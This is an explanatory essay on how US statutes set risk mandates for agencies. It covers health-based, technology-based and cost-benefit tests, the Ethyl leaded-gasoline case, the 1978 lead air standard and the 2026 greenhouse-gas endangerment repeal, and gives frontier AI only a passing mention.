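# Health-based, technology-based and cost-benefit mandates for agencies that regulate risk, including frontier AI

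## How a statute tells an agency how much risk to allow

When the US Congress wants to limit a danger such as lead in the air or benzene in a factory, it usually leaves the limit to an agency. It passes a statute that gives the agency power to issue binding rules and states the test the agency must use to decide how strict to be. This test is the agency's mandate. A health-based mandate requires the agency to set the level that protects people, without regard to cost. A technology-based mandate requires it to set the level that control technology can achieve. A cost-benefit mandate requires it to regulate only where, or only as far as, the benefits justify the costs. The same substance can have very different limits under different mandates, and industries, unions and environmental groups have fought in court over which one applies for half a century. Legislators now face the same choice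 for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, whose worst dangers nobody has been able to measure.

### Why Congress leaves the number to an agency

Congress leaves risk limits to agencies mostly because there are too many for it to set itself. *Environmental Protection Laws* (Ashford and Caldart, 2017) reports that federal workplace lists include 13,000 toxic substances. Each one raises its own questions of toxicology, exposure and engineering, and the answers change. In 1997 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, cut its limit for the solvent methylene chloride from 500 parts per million to 25 without a new act of Congress. *Congress and the Stability of the Cost-Benefit Analysis Consensus* (Cecot, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which Congress passes broad laws and leaves the details to agencies staffed with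 technical experts.

Under the constitutional nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates a decision, and the statute's mandate supplies one. Most statutes set the criteria an agency uses, but few specify how far it should reduce a risk, according to Baram in *Use of Comparative Risk Methods in Regulatory and Common Law*. As a result, agencies working under different statutes can set different limits for the same chemical, so that a worker at a plant and a neighbor of the plant get different protection.

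### How an agency makes a rule

The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains that agency rules have the force of law and that Congress controls the power to write them mainly through procedure. Under the default procedure, set by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment. The agency considers the comments and then publishes a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose.

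The final rule may differ from the proposal, but not so much that it surprises the affected companies and denies them the chance to object. An agency may skip the proposal if it has good cause. GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives natural disasters and public health emergencies as examples. Repealing a rule generally takes the same steps as making one, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), which cites a 2015 Supreme Court decision. A new administration that wants to remove a limit therefore has to propose its repeal, take comments and defend the result.

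### What a court checks

Once the rule is final, people it concretely injures can ask a federal court to set it aside. The judges review it on the grounds described in the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), not on whether they would have picked the same number.

Courts check whether Congress gave an agency the power it used. For forty years they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. Sometimes the best reading is that Congress did give the agency discretion, for instance by letting it regulate as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then enforces the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency acted reasonably within them. On questions of great economic and political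 significance, the agency must point to clear authorization from Congress.

Some statutes, including the one that governs OSHA, direct courts to check whether substantial evidence in the record as a whole supports the agency's factual findings. Substantial evidence means enough for a reasonable person to accept the agency's conclusion.

Courts also review the agency's reasoning. They strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), for example, the Supreme Court put an air pollution rule on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably not answered one public comment adequately. A change of policy faces no stricter test than a first decision, as long as the agency gives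 reasons for the change.

An agency's mandate determines what it has to prove. In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up with decades of science in a single rule, which tightened the exposure limits for 212 substances and set first limits for another 164. A federal appeals court struck down the entire rule in 1992, ruling that OSHA had to show for each substance that the risk was significant and that the industry could feasibly meet the new limit. The old limits came back into force, and Ashford and Caldart report that OSHA has not managed a general update since.

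### The three families of mandate

The Clean Air Act contains the standard example of a health-based mandate. It directs EPA to limit common pollutants in outdoor air to levels "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. The margin makes the limits stricter to guard against harms not yet known or measured. EPA works back from the harm to a concentration, without considering the cost of cleanup.

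Under a technology-based mandate, the agency sets the limit according to what the best controls can do and what companies can afford. The best-known form is the feasibility mandate, and the best-known wording is in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires OSHA to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". Driesen, in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*, summarizes the principle as being as strict as possible while avoiding widespread plant shutdowns.

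A cost-benefit mandate requires the agency to compare a rule's benefits with its costs. The Consumer Product Safety Act, for example, allows a safety rule only if its expected benefits "bear a reasonable relationship to its costs". Other statutes use the phrase "unreasonable risk", which lawyers have usually read as requiring a similar comparison. Some statutes don't fit a single category. Some never mention cost, so courts have to decide whether the agency may consider it, and a few apply several tests in sequence.

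Explicit cost-benefit mandates are rare. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Only Two Statutory Provisions Protecting Health, Safety, and the Environment* sorts 31 provisions of US health, safety and environmental law: 11 are based on technology, 10 are based on effects on health or nature, 2 are phased bans, 5 balance several factors, 1 is a hybrid and only 2 require cost-benefit analysis. The Center is an advocacy group that opposes cost-benefit analysis, and its sorting is open to dispute. For example, it classes the main pesticide and chemical statutes as "multi-factor balancing", while Luken and Clark (1990), in *How Efficient Are EPA's Regulations?*, treat both as risk-benefit laws. Even if all five balancing provisions and the hybrid were counted as cost-benefit mandates, the total would be only 8 of the 31. The count also gives every provision equal weight, although the one on outdoor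 air quality affects most of the economy.

Before 1972, federal law asked states to set water quality standards, in effect the most pollution a river could carry and still be safe for drinking, fishing or boating. This approach failed, as *The Risk in Technology-Based Standards* (McCubbin, 2006) describes. Few states adopted the standards, and to act against a factory, regulators had to show that it was causing the river to violate them. In 1972, Congress switched to limits based on the best available technology, which a regulator can enforce by checking a single discharge pipe. It made a similar switch for hazardous air pollutants in 1990. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that for many of these pollutants, including many carcinogens, scientists had found no safe level on which to base a limit.

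McCubbin thinks these kinds of mandate overlap more than textbooks suggest. After reviewing more than 100 EPA regulations, she concludes that whether a technology counts as "feasible" or "available" depends on whether its costs seem worth its benefits "in some vague sense". On her account, the agency weighs costs against benefits even under a technology-based mandate, which lets it do so out of the public's sight.

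### One pollutant, three answers

In an invented case, a workplace pollutant kills 60 people a year. The agency can take no action (A) or choose one of three limits. The industry could pay for limit C and stay in business, and analysts value each death avoided at $13 million.

| Limit | Cost per year | Deaths per year | Value of the further deaths avoided | Further cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no rule) | $0 | 60 | – | – |
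| B | $100 million | 20 | $520 million | $100 million |
| C | $900 million | 5 | $195 million | $800 million |
| D | the industry closes | 0 | $65 million | the rest of the industry |

Under a cost-benefit mandate, the agency chooses B. Moving from A to B avoids 40 deaths, a benefit valued at $520 million, and costs $100 million. Moving from B to C avoids another 15 deaths, valued at $195 million, but costs a further $800 million. Under a feasibility mandate, the agency chooses C, the strictest limit the industry can survive. Under a health-based mandate, it chooses D, because people still die at every other level.

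The feasibility mandate does not weigh benefits against costs. If C prevented only one more death than B, instead of 15, the mandate would still require C because the industry could still afford it. If the industry were so poor that even $100 million would shut it down, the mandate would rule out B, although B's benefits are worth five times its cost.

The wording of a cost-benefit mandate also affects which option an agency can choose. Suppose that C costs $600 million rather than $900 million. Its total benefits, 55 deaths avoided or $715 million, now exceed its total costs. An agency whose statute says only that benefits must exceed costs could choose C. An agency that must get the largest net benefit would still have to choose B, because C costs $500 million more than B but adds only $195 million in benefits.

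Luken and Clark, who had both headed economic analysis units at EPA, compared the three approaches in the pulp and paper industry from 1973 to 1984. Technology-based water rules cost the mills they studied $96.6 million a year and produced benefits worth $36.6 million. Health-based limits on airborne particles roughly broke even, with $24.2 million in costs and $25.1 million in benefits. Rules on sulfur odors, which let states balance nuisance against cost, did best, with $55.8 million in costs and $86.9 million in benefits. Each approach dealt with a different pollutant, so the study cannot separate the effect of the mandate from the effect of the problem. It also counted only recreation among the benefits of clean water. Luken and Clark think the health-based limits broke even because local officials were lenient with mills where cleanup was expensive and few people were at risk. On this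 account, cost affected how officials enforced the standard even though it had no place in setting it.

### What $13 million per life means

The $13 million in the example is a value of a statistical life, not a price on any particular person. Economists derive it from what people accept or pay for small changes in risk. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions job choices and consumer purchases as decisions in which people already weigh such risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,300 a year to take a job with an added 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death. Each year, they together accept $13 million for a risk that will kill, on average, one of them.

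Official values of a statistical life rise with prices and incomes. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $9.1 million for 2012, $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025, the current value. These increases don't change the choice between B and C in the invented case, because the value would have to pass $53 million before C beat B.

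Whether analysts can count the deaths at all matters far more. Sinden's *The Shaky Legal and Policy Foundations of Cost-Benefit Orthodoxy in Environmental Law* examined 13 years of major EPA rules and found that the agency left significant categories of benefits unquantified 80 percent of the time. Sinden thought the data were decent for only one pollutant, fine particles. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", as quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that the agency would still consider lives saved, according to ABC News (2026). W. Kip Viscusi, an economist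 who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Newsday that giving expected lives saved a value of zero was "unprecedented". Uncertainty is a fair reason to publish a wide range, but leaving the figure blank is harder to defend because readers will take a blank in a table of dollar figures for a zero.

### Cost-benefit analysis by presidential order

Few statutes require cost-benefit analysis, but agencies produce a lot of it because presidents tell them to. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 set up central review of most agencies' rules in the White House, through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Order 12866, which kept much of the review process. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), Clinton's order requires agencies to analyze the costs and benefits of rules with large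 economic effects and ensure that the benefits justify the costs. The order is still in use. The Office of Management and Budget's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposed rule on immigration fees that arrived for review in August 2026. People still argue about which rules the order should cover, and *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) presents two tax policy specialists' case for leaving out tax and benefit rules.

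An order of this kind cannot override a statute that forbids weighing cost, because the agency's power to regulate comes from Congress and the president cannot amend an act of Congress by instructing the officials who carry it out. Both orders include this limit and apply only "to the extent permitted by law". If an agency loosened a health-based limit to save money, a court would set the rule aside as arbitrary because the agency had relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider. EPA therefore prepares and publishes cost-benefit analyses of its outdoor air standards but may not use them to choose the standards.

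A feasibility mandate also prevents an agency from setting limits by cost-benefit analysis. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that Congress had already balanced costs against benefits when it wrote "to the extent feasible". Even if White House economists pointed out that limit C costs $800 million more than limit B for $195 million in benefits, OSHA would still have to issue C.

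## Leaded gasoline and the power to act before harm is proved

Besides giving an agency a mandate, many statutes set a condition it must meet before it can impose any limit. The usual condition in the Clean Air Act is that a pollutant endangers public health or welfare, and EPA's formal judgment that it does is called an endangerment finding. The amount of proof required matters most for new dangers, because conclusive evidence may not arrive until people have been exposed to the pollutant for decades. In the leading case, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to EPA's national rules, voted five to four to uphold a rule that cut the lead in gasoline.

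### The evidence against lead

Oil companies had added lead to gasoline since 1923 because it lets engines run at higher compression without knocking. By the 1970s about 90 percent of US gasoline contained it, and car exhaust produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. Nobody disputed that lead is a poison, but symptoms usually appeared at 80 to 100 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and most people had 10 to 30. People also took in lead from food, and some children ate peeling lead paint, so it was hard to tell how much harm the exhaust did.

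The Clean Air Act of 1970 let EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA proposed limits on lead in 1972 and, after heavy criticism, proposed them again in January 1973 on a revised theory. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and that October the D.C. Circuit gave EPA 30 days to decide. The final rule required refiners to cut lead in steps over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon of gasoline. EPA found that lead from exhaust presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. It treated 40 micrograms of lead in the blood as its warning level and estimated that up to a quarter of urban children were above it.

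The theoretical evidence was EPA's calculation of how much lead in the air would bring a person's blood to the 40-microgram level. A researcher named Kehoe had brought one subject's blood to that level by raising his intake to 600 micrograms of lead a day. The body absorbs about 10 percent of the lead in food, so this man was absorbing about 60 micrograms a day. A person absorbs 20 to 30 micrograms a day from an ordinary diet, so the air would have to supply about another 30. A man who breathes 20 cubic meters of air a day and absorbs 30 percent of the lead in it would absorb that amount if the air contained 5 micrograms per cubic meter (20 × 5 × 0.30 = 30). Parts of several large cities already had that much lead in their air.

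The epidemiological evidence was less consistent. The Seven Cities Study found that New Yorkers breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less of it in their blood. EPA attributed this to diet, which the study had not measured, and looked instead at comparisons within a single metropolitan area. In those comparisons, city residents consistently had more lead in their blood than suburban residents. The court conceded that the population studies, even together, might not have justified the rule.

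EPA also had two clinical studies. In Albany, prisoners volunteered to live in a chamber for 23 hours a day. Among those who breathed 10.9 micrograms of lead per cubic meter, blood lead rose from about 20 micrograms to 37 in 18 weeks. It barely changed in a control group that ate the same diet but breathed cleaner air. In the other study, researchers gave a man food containing traceable lead isotopes and had him breathe air with 2 micrograms per cubic meter, a common level in big cities. They concluded that 28 percent of the lead in his blood came from the air. He was absorbing about 15 micrograms a day from the air, compared with the 12 that EPA's formula would have predicted. The researchers had only preliminary results from a second subject.

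Each study had obvious flaws, but the flaws differed. The calculation assumed a standard man, the surveys could not control diet, and the experiments had few subjects. Such different flaws were unlikely to all skew the results in the same direction, and the majority relied on this when it said that inconclusive studies can together support a conclusion.

### Judge Wright's argument

A three-judge panel struck down the rule in December 1974. The full court reheard the case, and Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority.

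The lead companies argued that EPA had to prove actual harm. Wright answered that the word "endanger" required no such proof, since a hurricane endangers a town even if it turns away at the last moment. He also pointed to a neighboring section, which let EPA list a pollutant for national air standards only if it "has an adverse effect" on health. He inferred that Congress would have used similar wording for fuel additives if it had wanted to require proof of actual harm.

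Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued as a fallback that the harm must at least be probable. Wright replied that danger depends on both probability and severity, so either a small chance of a great harm or a large chance of a smaller one can count as danger. In the simplest version of this idea, an agency may act once probability × severity reaches some threshold *D*. The probability it has to show is then *D* divided by the severity, so a harm ten times as bad justifies action at a tenth of the probability.

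Wright did not set a value for *D* and thought courts should decide case by case. In a footnote, he limited the idea. A trivial harm might not justify a national rule even if it were certain. At the other extreme, his court had earlier let the Atomic Energy Commission give only minimal attention to the worst class of reactor accident because one was so unlikely. Without a limit for improbable harms, anyone who could describe a terrible enough outcome could justify regulating it. The lead case did not test this limit, because EPA claimed a significant risk of a serious and familiar disease.

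Wright also argued that a demand for certainty would defeat a statute meant to prevent harm, because certainty would come only after the damage. City air had held so much lead for only 15 to 20 years, too short a time to show the effects of a lifetime's exposure. Everyone breathed it, so scientists could find no proper control group. They also could not easily separate the effects of lead in exhaust from those of lead from other sources, and they could not ethically test harmful doses on people.

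He added that scientists usually want 95 percent certainty before they call something a fact, while a civil jury needs just over 50 percent. (This loosely describes statistical significance, which limits false alarms and does not measure how likely a claim is to be true.) In his view, an agency should have at least as much freedom as a jury. It could draw conclusions from trends, theory and incomplete data, though not from "hunches or wild guesses", and the court would not insist on proof of every step from cause to effect.

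Last, the companies argued that EPA could regulate lead exhaust only if it was dangerous by itself. Wright responded with a hypothetical example in which air alone would put 30 micrograms of lead in a person's blood and food alone would put in another 30. Neither amount is dangerous, but the total of 60 is. If EPA had to consider each source in isolation, it could never regulate either. Wright still required that a source contribute significantly to the total.

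### The dissenters' reply

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, joined by two colleagues, thought the dispute over the legal standard was largely semantic. He mainly objected that EPA had a weak case and had used evidence selectively. The Seven Cities Study had tested 1,935 people and found at most three with blood lead at or above EPA's warning level. Another study tested 150 people, including Los Angeles taxi drivers who worked in very dirty air, and found only one person at that level, who was thought to drink moonshine whiskey, another possible source of lead. EPA's scientific critics included the White House science office and the departments of Commerce, the Interior, and Health, Education and Welfare.

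Wilkey's best point was that EPA had been inconsistent. It dismissed the comparison between New York and Philadelphia because nobody had controlled for diet, but accepted comparisons between city and suburb that had the same flaw. Wilkey doubted that people in Harlem and Scarsdale ate the same food. The majority said that diets vary less within one area, which is plausible, but EPA had not shown it.

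He also rejected the idea of assessing a risk without proving facts. He argued that if leaded gasoline was going to hurt people, it should have done so in the 50 years Americans had been burning it, and the evidence should be in the record. This is a fair test for harms that appear quickly, but it works less well for those that build up slowly or that doctors do not yet know how to look for. EPA was worried about effects on children's behavior and fine motor skills at lead levels too low to cause recognizable poisoning.

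Wilkey thought a second theory in the rule, that toddlers swallowed exhaust lead in street dust, was guesswork because toddlers do not play in heavy traffic. EPA itself called the theory a hypothesis. The agency had issued its final health document on the same day as the rule, so critics had no formal chance to comment on the newest studies. Judge George MacKinnon, who dissented separately, accepted that the statute was precautionary but wanted EPA to take comments and try again with a better factual basis.

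### How closely judges should read the science

The majority went through the studies in detail but insisted it was only checking whether EPA had been rational. Two judges who agreed with the result disagreed about whether courts should examine the scientific evidence at all. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought it was dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to do so, because judges with opposing views would reach plausible but simplistic conclusions about which study to believe. He wanted courts to make agencies follow procedures that exposed their reasoning to scientists and the public.

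Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress gives agencies broad powers partly because it expects courts to check how they use them. Judges have to learn enough to tell whether an agency is being irrational, as they do in patent cases. If they approve a decision they do not understand, they falsely assure the public that somebody has checked it.

Leventhal's view mostly won. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court barred judges from imposing procedures on agencies beyond those the law requires, which ruled out much of Bazelon's alternative. Courts kept examining agencies' reasoning under the "arbitrary and capricious" test. But the lead case shows that Bazelon had reason to worry. The two judges who first struck down the rule looked closely at the science and reached a conclusion that later evidence contradicted.

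### Asbestos in Lake Superior

Wright drew support from a case with much weaker evidence. The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore in Minnesota and dumped about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained fibers resembling asbestos, and Duluth and other towns got their drinking water from the lake. In April 1974 a trial judge ordered the company to stop immediately, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1974).

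In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit held that an unproved theory of harm was enough to bring asbestos discharges under a federal water pollution law. The law covered discharges "endangering" health, and the judges read the word to include potential harm. Asbestos was known to cause cancer in workers who inhaled it, but nobody knew whether drinking it did. The theory that it did rested on workers who had developed stomach and bowel cancers, perhaps because they had swallowed some of the fibers they breathed in. Investigators had not found the fibers in the bodies of long-time residents, and animal studies were ambiguous about whether the gut absorbs them.

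The appeals court did not let the trial judge's deadline stand, however. Resources' *Compromise on Taconite* reports that the plant produced 12 percent of the nation's iron ore, and that the court thought the danger neither imminent nor certain enough to justify the economic damage of an immediate shutdown. The court gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its dumping onto land. The low probability of harm did not stop the court from acting, but both the probability and the economic cost affected how fast the company had to comply. EPA's lead rule similarly required a gradual reduction instead of a ban.

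The case was a less independent precedent than it looks, because the Eighth Circuit had taken much of its reading of "endangering" from the dissent in the first round of the lead case. Wright then cited the Eighth Circuit as confirmation of the same reading.

### Congress adopts the precautionary reading

In 1977 Congress wrote the precautionary reading into the Clean Air Act, so that it no longer depended on a court decision with a one-vote majority. It replaced "will endanger" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", and put the same phrase into the sections on car emissions, factories and national air standards. It also made clear that the decision lay in the EPA administrator's "judgment". The House committee endorsed the majority in *Ethyl* and said in its report that the administrator should assess risks and not wait for proof of harm. EPA no longer had to find an actual "adverse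 effect" before it listed a pollutant for national air standards, which removed the contrast Wright had partly relied on.

The same amendments also gave Wilkey something he wanted. They required EPA to publish the data and methods behind a proposed air rule with the proposal, and barred it from basing the final rule on data it had not placed in the public file.

The precautionary wording is in the Clean Air Act, and agencies that act under other laws can face a heavier burden of proof. OSHA, for instance, has had to show a significant risk since the Supreme Court's 1980 ruling on benzene.

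### What happened to the lead in people's blood

A large government survey, the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, soon provided much better evidence than the court had. It took blood from a national sample of Americans from 1976 to 1980. Over that period, average blood lead fell by about 37 percent, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per deciliter, closely tracking the amount of lead used in gasoline, which fell by roughly half. Wilkey had quoted an EPA scientist's estimate that air lead explained only 3 percent of the difference in blood lead between city and suburb. A contribution that small is very hard to reconcile with the national decline.

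The survey does not measure the effect of the *Ethyl* rule alone. Much of the decline came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded fuel, because lead ruins catalytic converters. A separate EPA rule already required gas stations to sell that fuel. Still, the survey showed that lead from gasoline was getting into people in significant amounts, which was the scientific question in the case.

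It also gave economists the data for a cost-benefit analysis, which EPA published in 1985, of cutting the limit for leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. EPA estimated that in 1986 the cut would add about $600 million to refining costs and bring benefits of about $1.9 billion, about three times as much. The benefits came from lower medical and special-education costs for children, less engine maintenance, better fuel economy and lower emissions of other pollutants. New research linking lead to high blood pressure in men would have added almost $6 billion, but EPA did not rely on it because it was so recent. EPA adopted the 0.1 gram limit, and leaded fuel for ordinary road vehicles became illegal in 1996.

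Precaution and cost-benefit analysis both supported cutting lead in gasoline, but the cost-benefit analysis could not have come first. In 1973 nobody could have credibly estimated the benefits, because nobody knew how much blood lead would fall if gasoline lead did. Analysts learned this by observing both fall, partly as a result of the rule.

Replacing lead created a new environmental problem. The statute required EPA to consider, before banning an additive, whether its replacement would be as harmful. In 1973 the agency judged that the likely substitutes for lead would be less harmful. Refiners later turned to another additive, MTBE. McGarity (2019) considers the removal of lead a striking success of environmental regulation, but describes how MTBE leaked into groundwater that supplied drinking water to cities across the country.

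### The greenhouse-gas finding and its repeal

EPA made its largest use of the precautionary standard in 2009, when it found that six greenhouse gases together endanger the health and welfare of current and future generations, and that new cars and trucks contribute to the problem. Two years earlier, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court had held that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act and that EPA could not cite general policy reasons for refusing to judge whether they are dangerous. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012, relying on *Ethyl* to rule that EPA did not have to name a numerical threshold at which climate change becomes dangerous.

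EPA rescinded the finding on February 12, 2026 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*), and repealed the vehicle standards that depended on it. The agency mainly argues that the statute's section on vehicles covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as lead and smog do, and that Congress would have to speak much more clearly before EPA could regulate cars to protect the global climate. But the words "air pollution" have no such geographical limit, and the act defines effects on welfare to include effects on "climate". EPA replies that *Massachusetts* settled only whether these gases are pollutants, and that a rule this significant needs the clear authorization that the Supreme Court now requires.

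EPA also argues that regulating vehicles would be futile because it would barely affect the climate. This resembles the lead companies' argument that each source should be judged by itself. In 2009 EPA put US road vehicles at about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions, and the same argument would apply to most other sources of that size. But *Ethyl* gives the agency some support, because Wright required a significant contribution and accepted that the effect of a single source matters when an agency decides whether controlling it would do any good. Gasoline produced about 90 percent of the lead in American air, so EPA could solve most of that problem by itself.

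Supporters of regulation now make the kind of procedural complaints that opponents made in the 1970s. In June 2026 environmental and health groups sued over how EPA had carried out the repeal (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). In a motion of July 29, states, cities and environmental groups objected that EPA had replaced the analysis behind its futility argument between the proposal and the final rule, using methods and data it had not disclosed. Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, quotes the motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* and considers it a stalling tactic. Wilkey raised much the same objection to the lead rule, but today's challengers can rely on the 1977 disclosure requirements.

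The case has moved slowly. The first challengers went to the D.C. Circuit on February 18, and in April the court put off the main briefs until it had dealt with preliminary motions (Menton 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). The case was still pending on November 19. EPA has since extended its argument to power plants. On September 14 it repealed their 2024 carbon limits and proposed to remove their remaining greenhouse-gas standards (Jones 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*). Opponents have challenged that repeal too.

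EPA could have defended a repeal based on science more easily under *Ethyl*. The majority remarked that it might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead, since the record contained evidence for almost any conclusion. A precautionary standard lets an agency act on uncertain evidence, but judges who defer to the agency's reading of that evidence may also defer when it declines to act. EPA instead rested its repeal mainly on the meaning of the statute, a question on which courts no longer defer to it. A win on that question would be harder for a later administration to reverse. If the judges uphold the repeal only because regulating cars would be futile, a later administration could make a new finding on a better record. But if they agree that the act does not cover global pollution, Congress would have to amend the law to restore the power, whatever the evidence about the climate.

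## The 1978 air standard for lead, set on health alone

An endangerment finding allows EPA to act against a pollutant but does not determine how strict the limit should be. For common outdoor pollutants, the Clean Air Act sets a health-based mandate. The 1978 limit on lead in the air shows how EPA turns that mandate into a number. The agency at first relied on removing lead from gasoline, and began work on an air standard only after the Natural Resources Defense Council sued and a court ordered it to. The lead industry challenged the standard, but the D.C. Circuit reviewed EPA's reasoning step by step and upheld it in *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (1980).

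### How national air standards work

Once EPA lists a pollutant, it must publish a review of the latest science on the pollutant's effects and propose a national standard. The main standard has to be "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". It is a concentration in the air, the same everywhere in the country, and sets no requirements for individual factories. Each state writes a plan of emission limits to bring its air down to the standard. Under the law as it stood in 1978, states had three years from EPA's approval of the plan to meet the standard, and EPA could give them two more.

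A Senate committee said in 1970 that the standards should protect especially sensitive people, such as those with asthma. EPA judges this by a representative sample of the sensitive group, so it does not have to protect the single most vulnerable person. The Supreme Court has since read "requisite" to mean neither more nor less strict than necessary.

### From a child's blood to a limit on air

EPA chose to protect children aged 1 to 5. Lead harms them at lower levels than it harms adults, and they swallow more of it because they put their hands and other objects in their mouths.

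The agency then had to decide how much lead a child's blood could safely hold. At 15 to 20 micrograms per deciliter, lead starts to interfere with the body's production of heme, which red blood cells need to carry oxygen. This causes erythrocyte protoporphyrin to build up in the cells. EPA judged that the buildup became harmful when blood lead reached 30 micrograms. Children show symptoms of anemia at about 40 and subtle damage to the nervous system at about 50, so a ceiling of 30 also left some room below those more serious effects.

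Children who breathe the same air have different amounts of lead in their blood. If the average child had 30 micrograms, about half would have more. EPA decided to keep 99.5 percent of children below 30 and calculated that this required an average of 15. It assumed that blood lead follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of blood lead follows a bell curve. In a bell curve, 99.5 percent of values are less than 2.58 standard deviations above the middle. If each standard deviation multiplies blood lead by 1.3, an average of 15 puts 99.5 percent of children below about 30.

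EPA estimated that food, paint and other sources besides air accounted for 12 of the 15 micrograms, which left 3 for air. It also estimated that each microgram of lead per cubic meter of air adds 2 micrograms to each deciliter of a child's blood. The limit followed:

(15 − 12) ÷ 2 = 1.5 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of air

### Where judgment entered

The arithmetic is simple, but EPA had to choose every number that went into it. Changing one choice at a time gives very different limits:

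| Change to EPA's calculation | Limit (micrograms per cubic meter) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| Other sources supply 14.4 micrograms, as in some studies EPA cited | 0.3 |
| Each unit of lead in air adds 1.3 to blood, as industry argued | 2.3 |
| Harm begins at 40, so the average can be 20 | 4.0 |

The limit is so sensitive to the estimate of lead from other sources because air supplied only a small part of the total. Raising that estimate by a fifth cuts the limit by four-fifths.

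The 99.5 percent target was also a choice, because nothing in the medical evidence favored it over 99.9 percent. EPA estimated that about 20,600 children in central cities would still exceed 30 micrograms if the air just met the standard. A 99.9 percent target would have protected most of them.

EPA had also arrived at 1.5 when it proposed the standard in December 1977, using a different calculation. It treated 15 micrograms as the level where harm begins and made that the target average. After critics objected that the effects at 15 were not clearly harmful, EPA doubled the harmful level to 30, but it also switched to the lognormal method, which brought the target average back to 15. The industry hinted that EPA had chosen the answer first. The coincidence does look suspicious, but the industry's own experts had recommended the lognormal method and used it to calculate the limits they preferred.

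### The industry's case against the standard

St. Joe Minerals, a lead producer, argued that EPA should have considered what the standard would cost and whether smelters could meet it. The company interpreted an "adequate" margin of safety as one the industry could afford. Judge Wright, who had also written the *Ethyl* opinion, called the argument "totally without merit". Where Congress wanted EPA to consider cost and feasibility, it said so, as in the act's section on new factories, but the section on national air standards mentions only health and welfare.

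The history of the act also supported setting the standard on health alone. The Senate committee had discussed feasibility and decided that health mattered more. It wrote that existing polluters "either should meet the standard of the law or be closed down". It also explained the margin of safety as protection against unidentified hazards, a purpose unrelated to cost. Wright concluded that a company unable to meet the standard had to take its case to Congress.

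The Lead Industries Association, a trade group, argued that Congress had worried about economic disruption and had therefore let EPA guard only against effects that were "clearly harmful". Protoporphyrin buildup was "subclinical", meaning that a laboratory test could detect it but a doctor examining the child could not. Wright answered that the word describes how doctors find an effect, not whether it does any damage. The Center for Disease Control already used the same effect, at the same 30 micrograms, to screen children for lead poisoning. Wright also found that the act did not require medical consensus and, as in *Ethyl*, declined to make EPA wait for certainty. He reasoned that a margin of safety against unknown effects would make no sense if EPA could act only on known ones.

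Both challengers also complained that EPA had counted the margin of safety several times. They wanted it to find the highest safe level of lead in air and then subtract one margin at the end. EPA replied that it had allowed for safety at two points, when it chose 30 micrograms as the ceiling and 99.5 percent as the share of children to protect. The court held that subtracting a margin at the end was acceptable but not required, and that Congress had left the choice of method to EPA.

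This was a sensible reading of a vague phrase, but when an agency builds caution into several steps, nobody can say how large the margin is, so nobody can easily argue that it is too large or too small.

The ban on considering cost applied only to setting the standard. When EPA (1978) announced the limit, it admitted that some smelters might be unable to meet it for technical or economic reasons. It said "a major disruption of this industry" was not acceptable and promised to work out a compliance program for each smelter and, if necessary, to consider asking Congress to change the act.

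### The limit falls by nine-tenths

EPA kept the limit at 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter for 30 years, although its staff suggested in 1990 that it could go as low as 0.5. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead*, the agency was under a court order to review the standard when it lowered the limit to 0.15 in October 2008.

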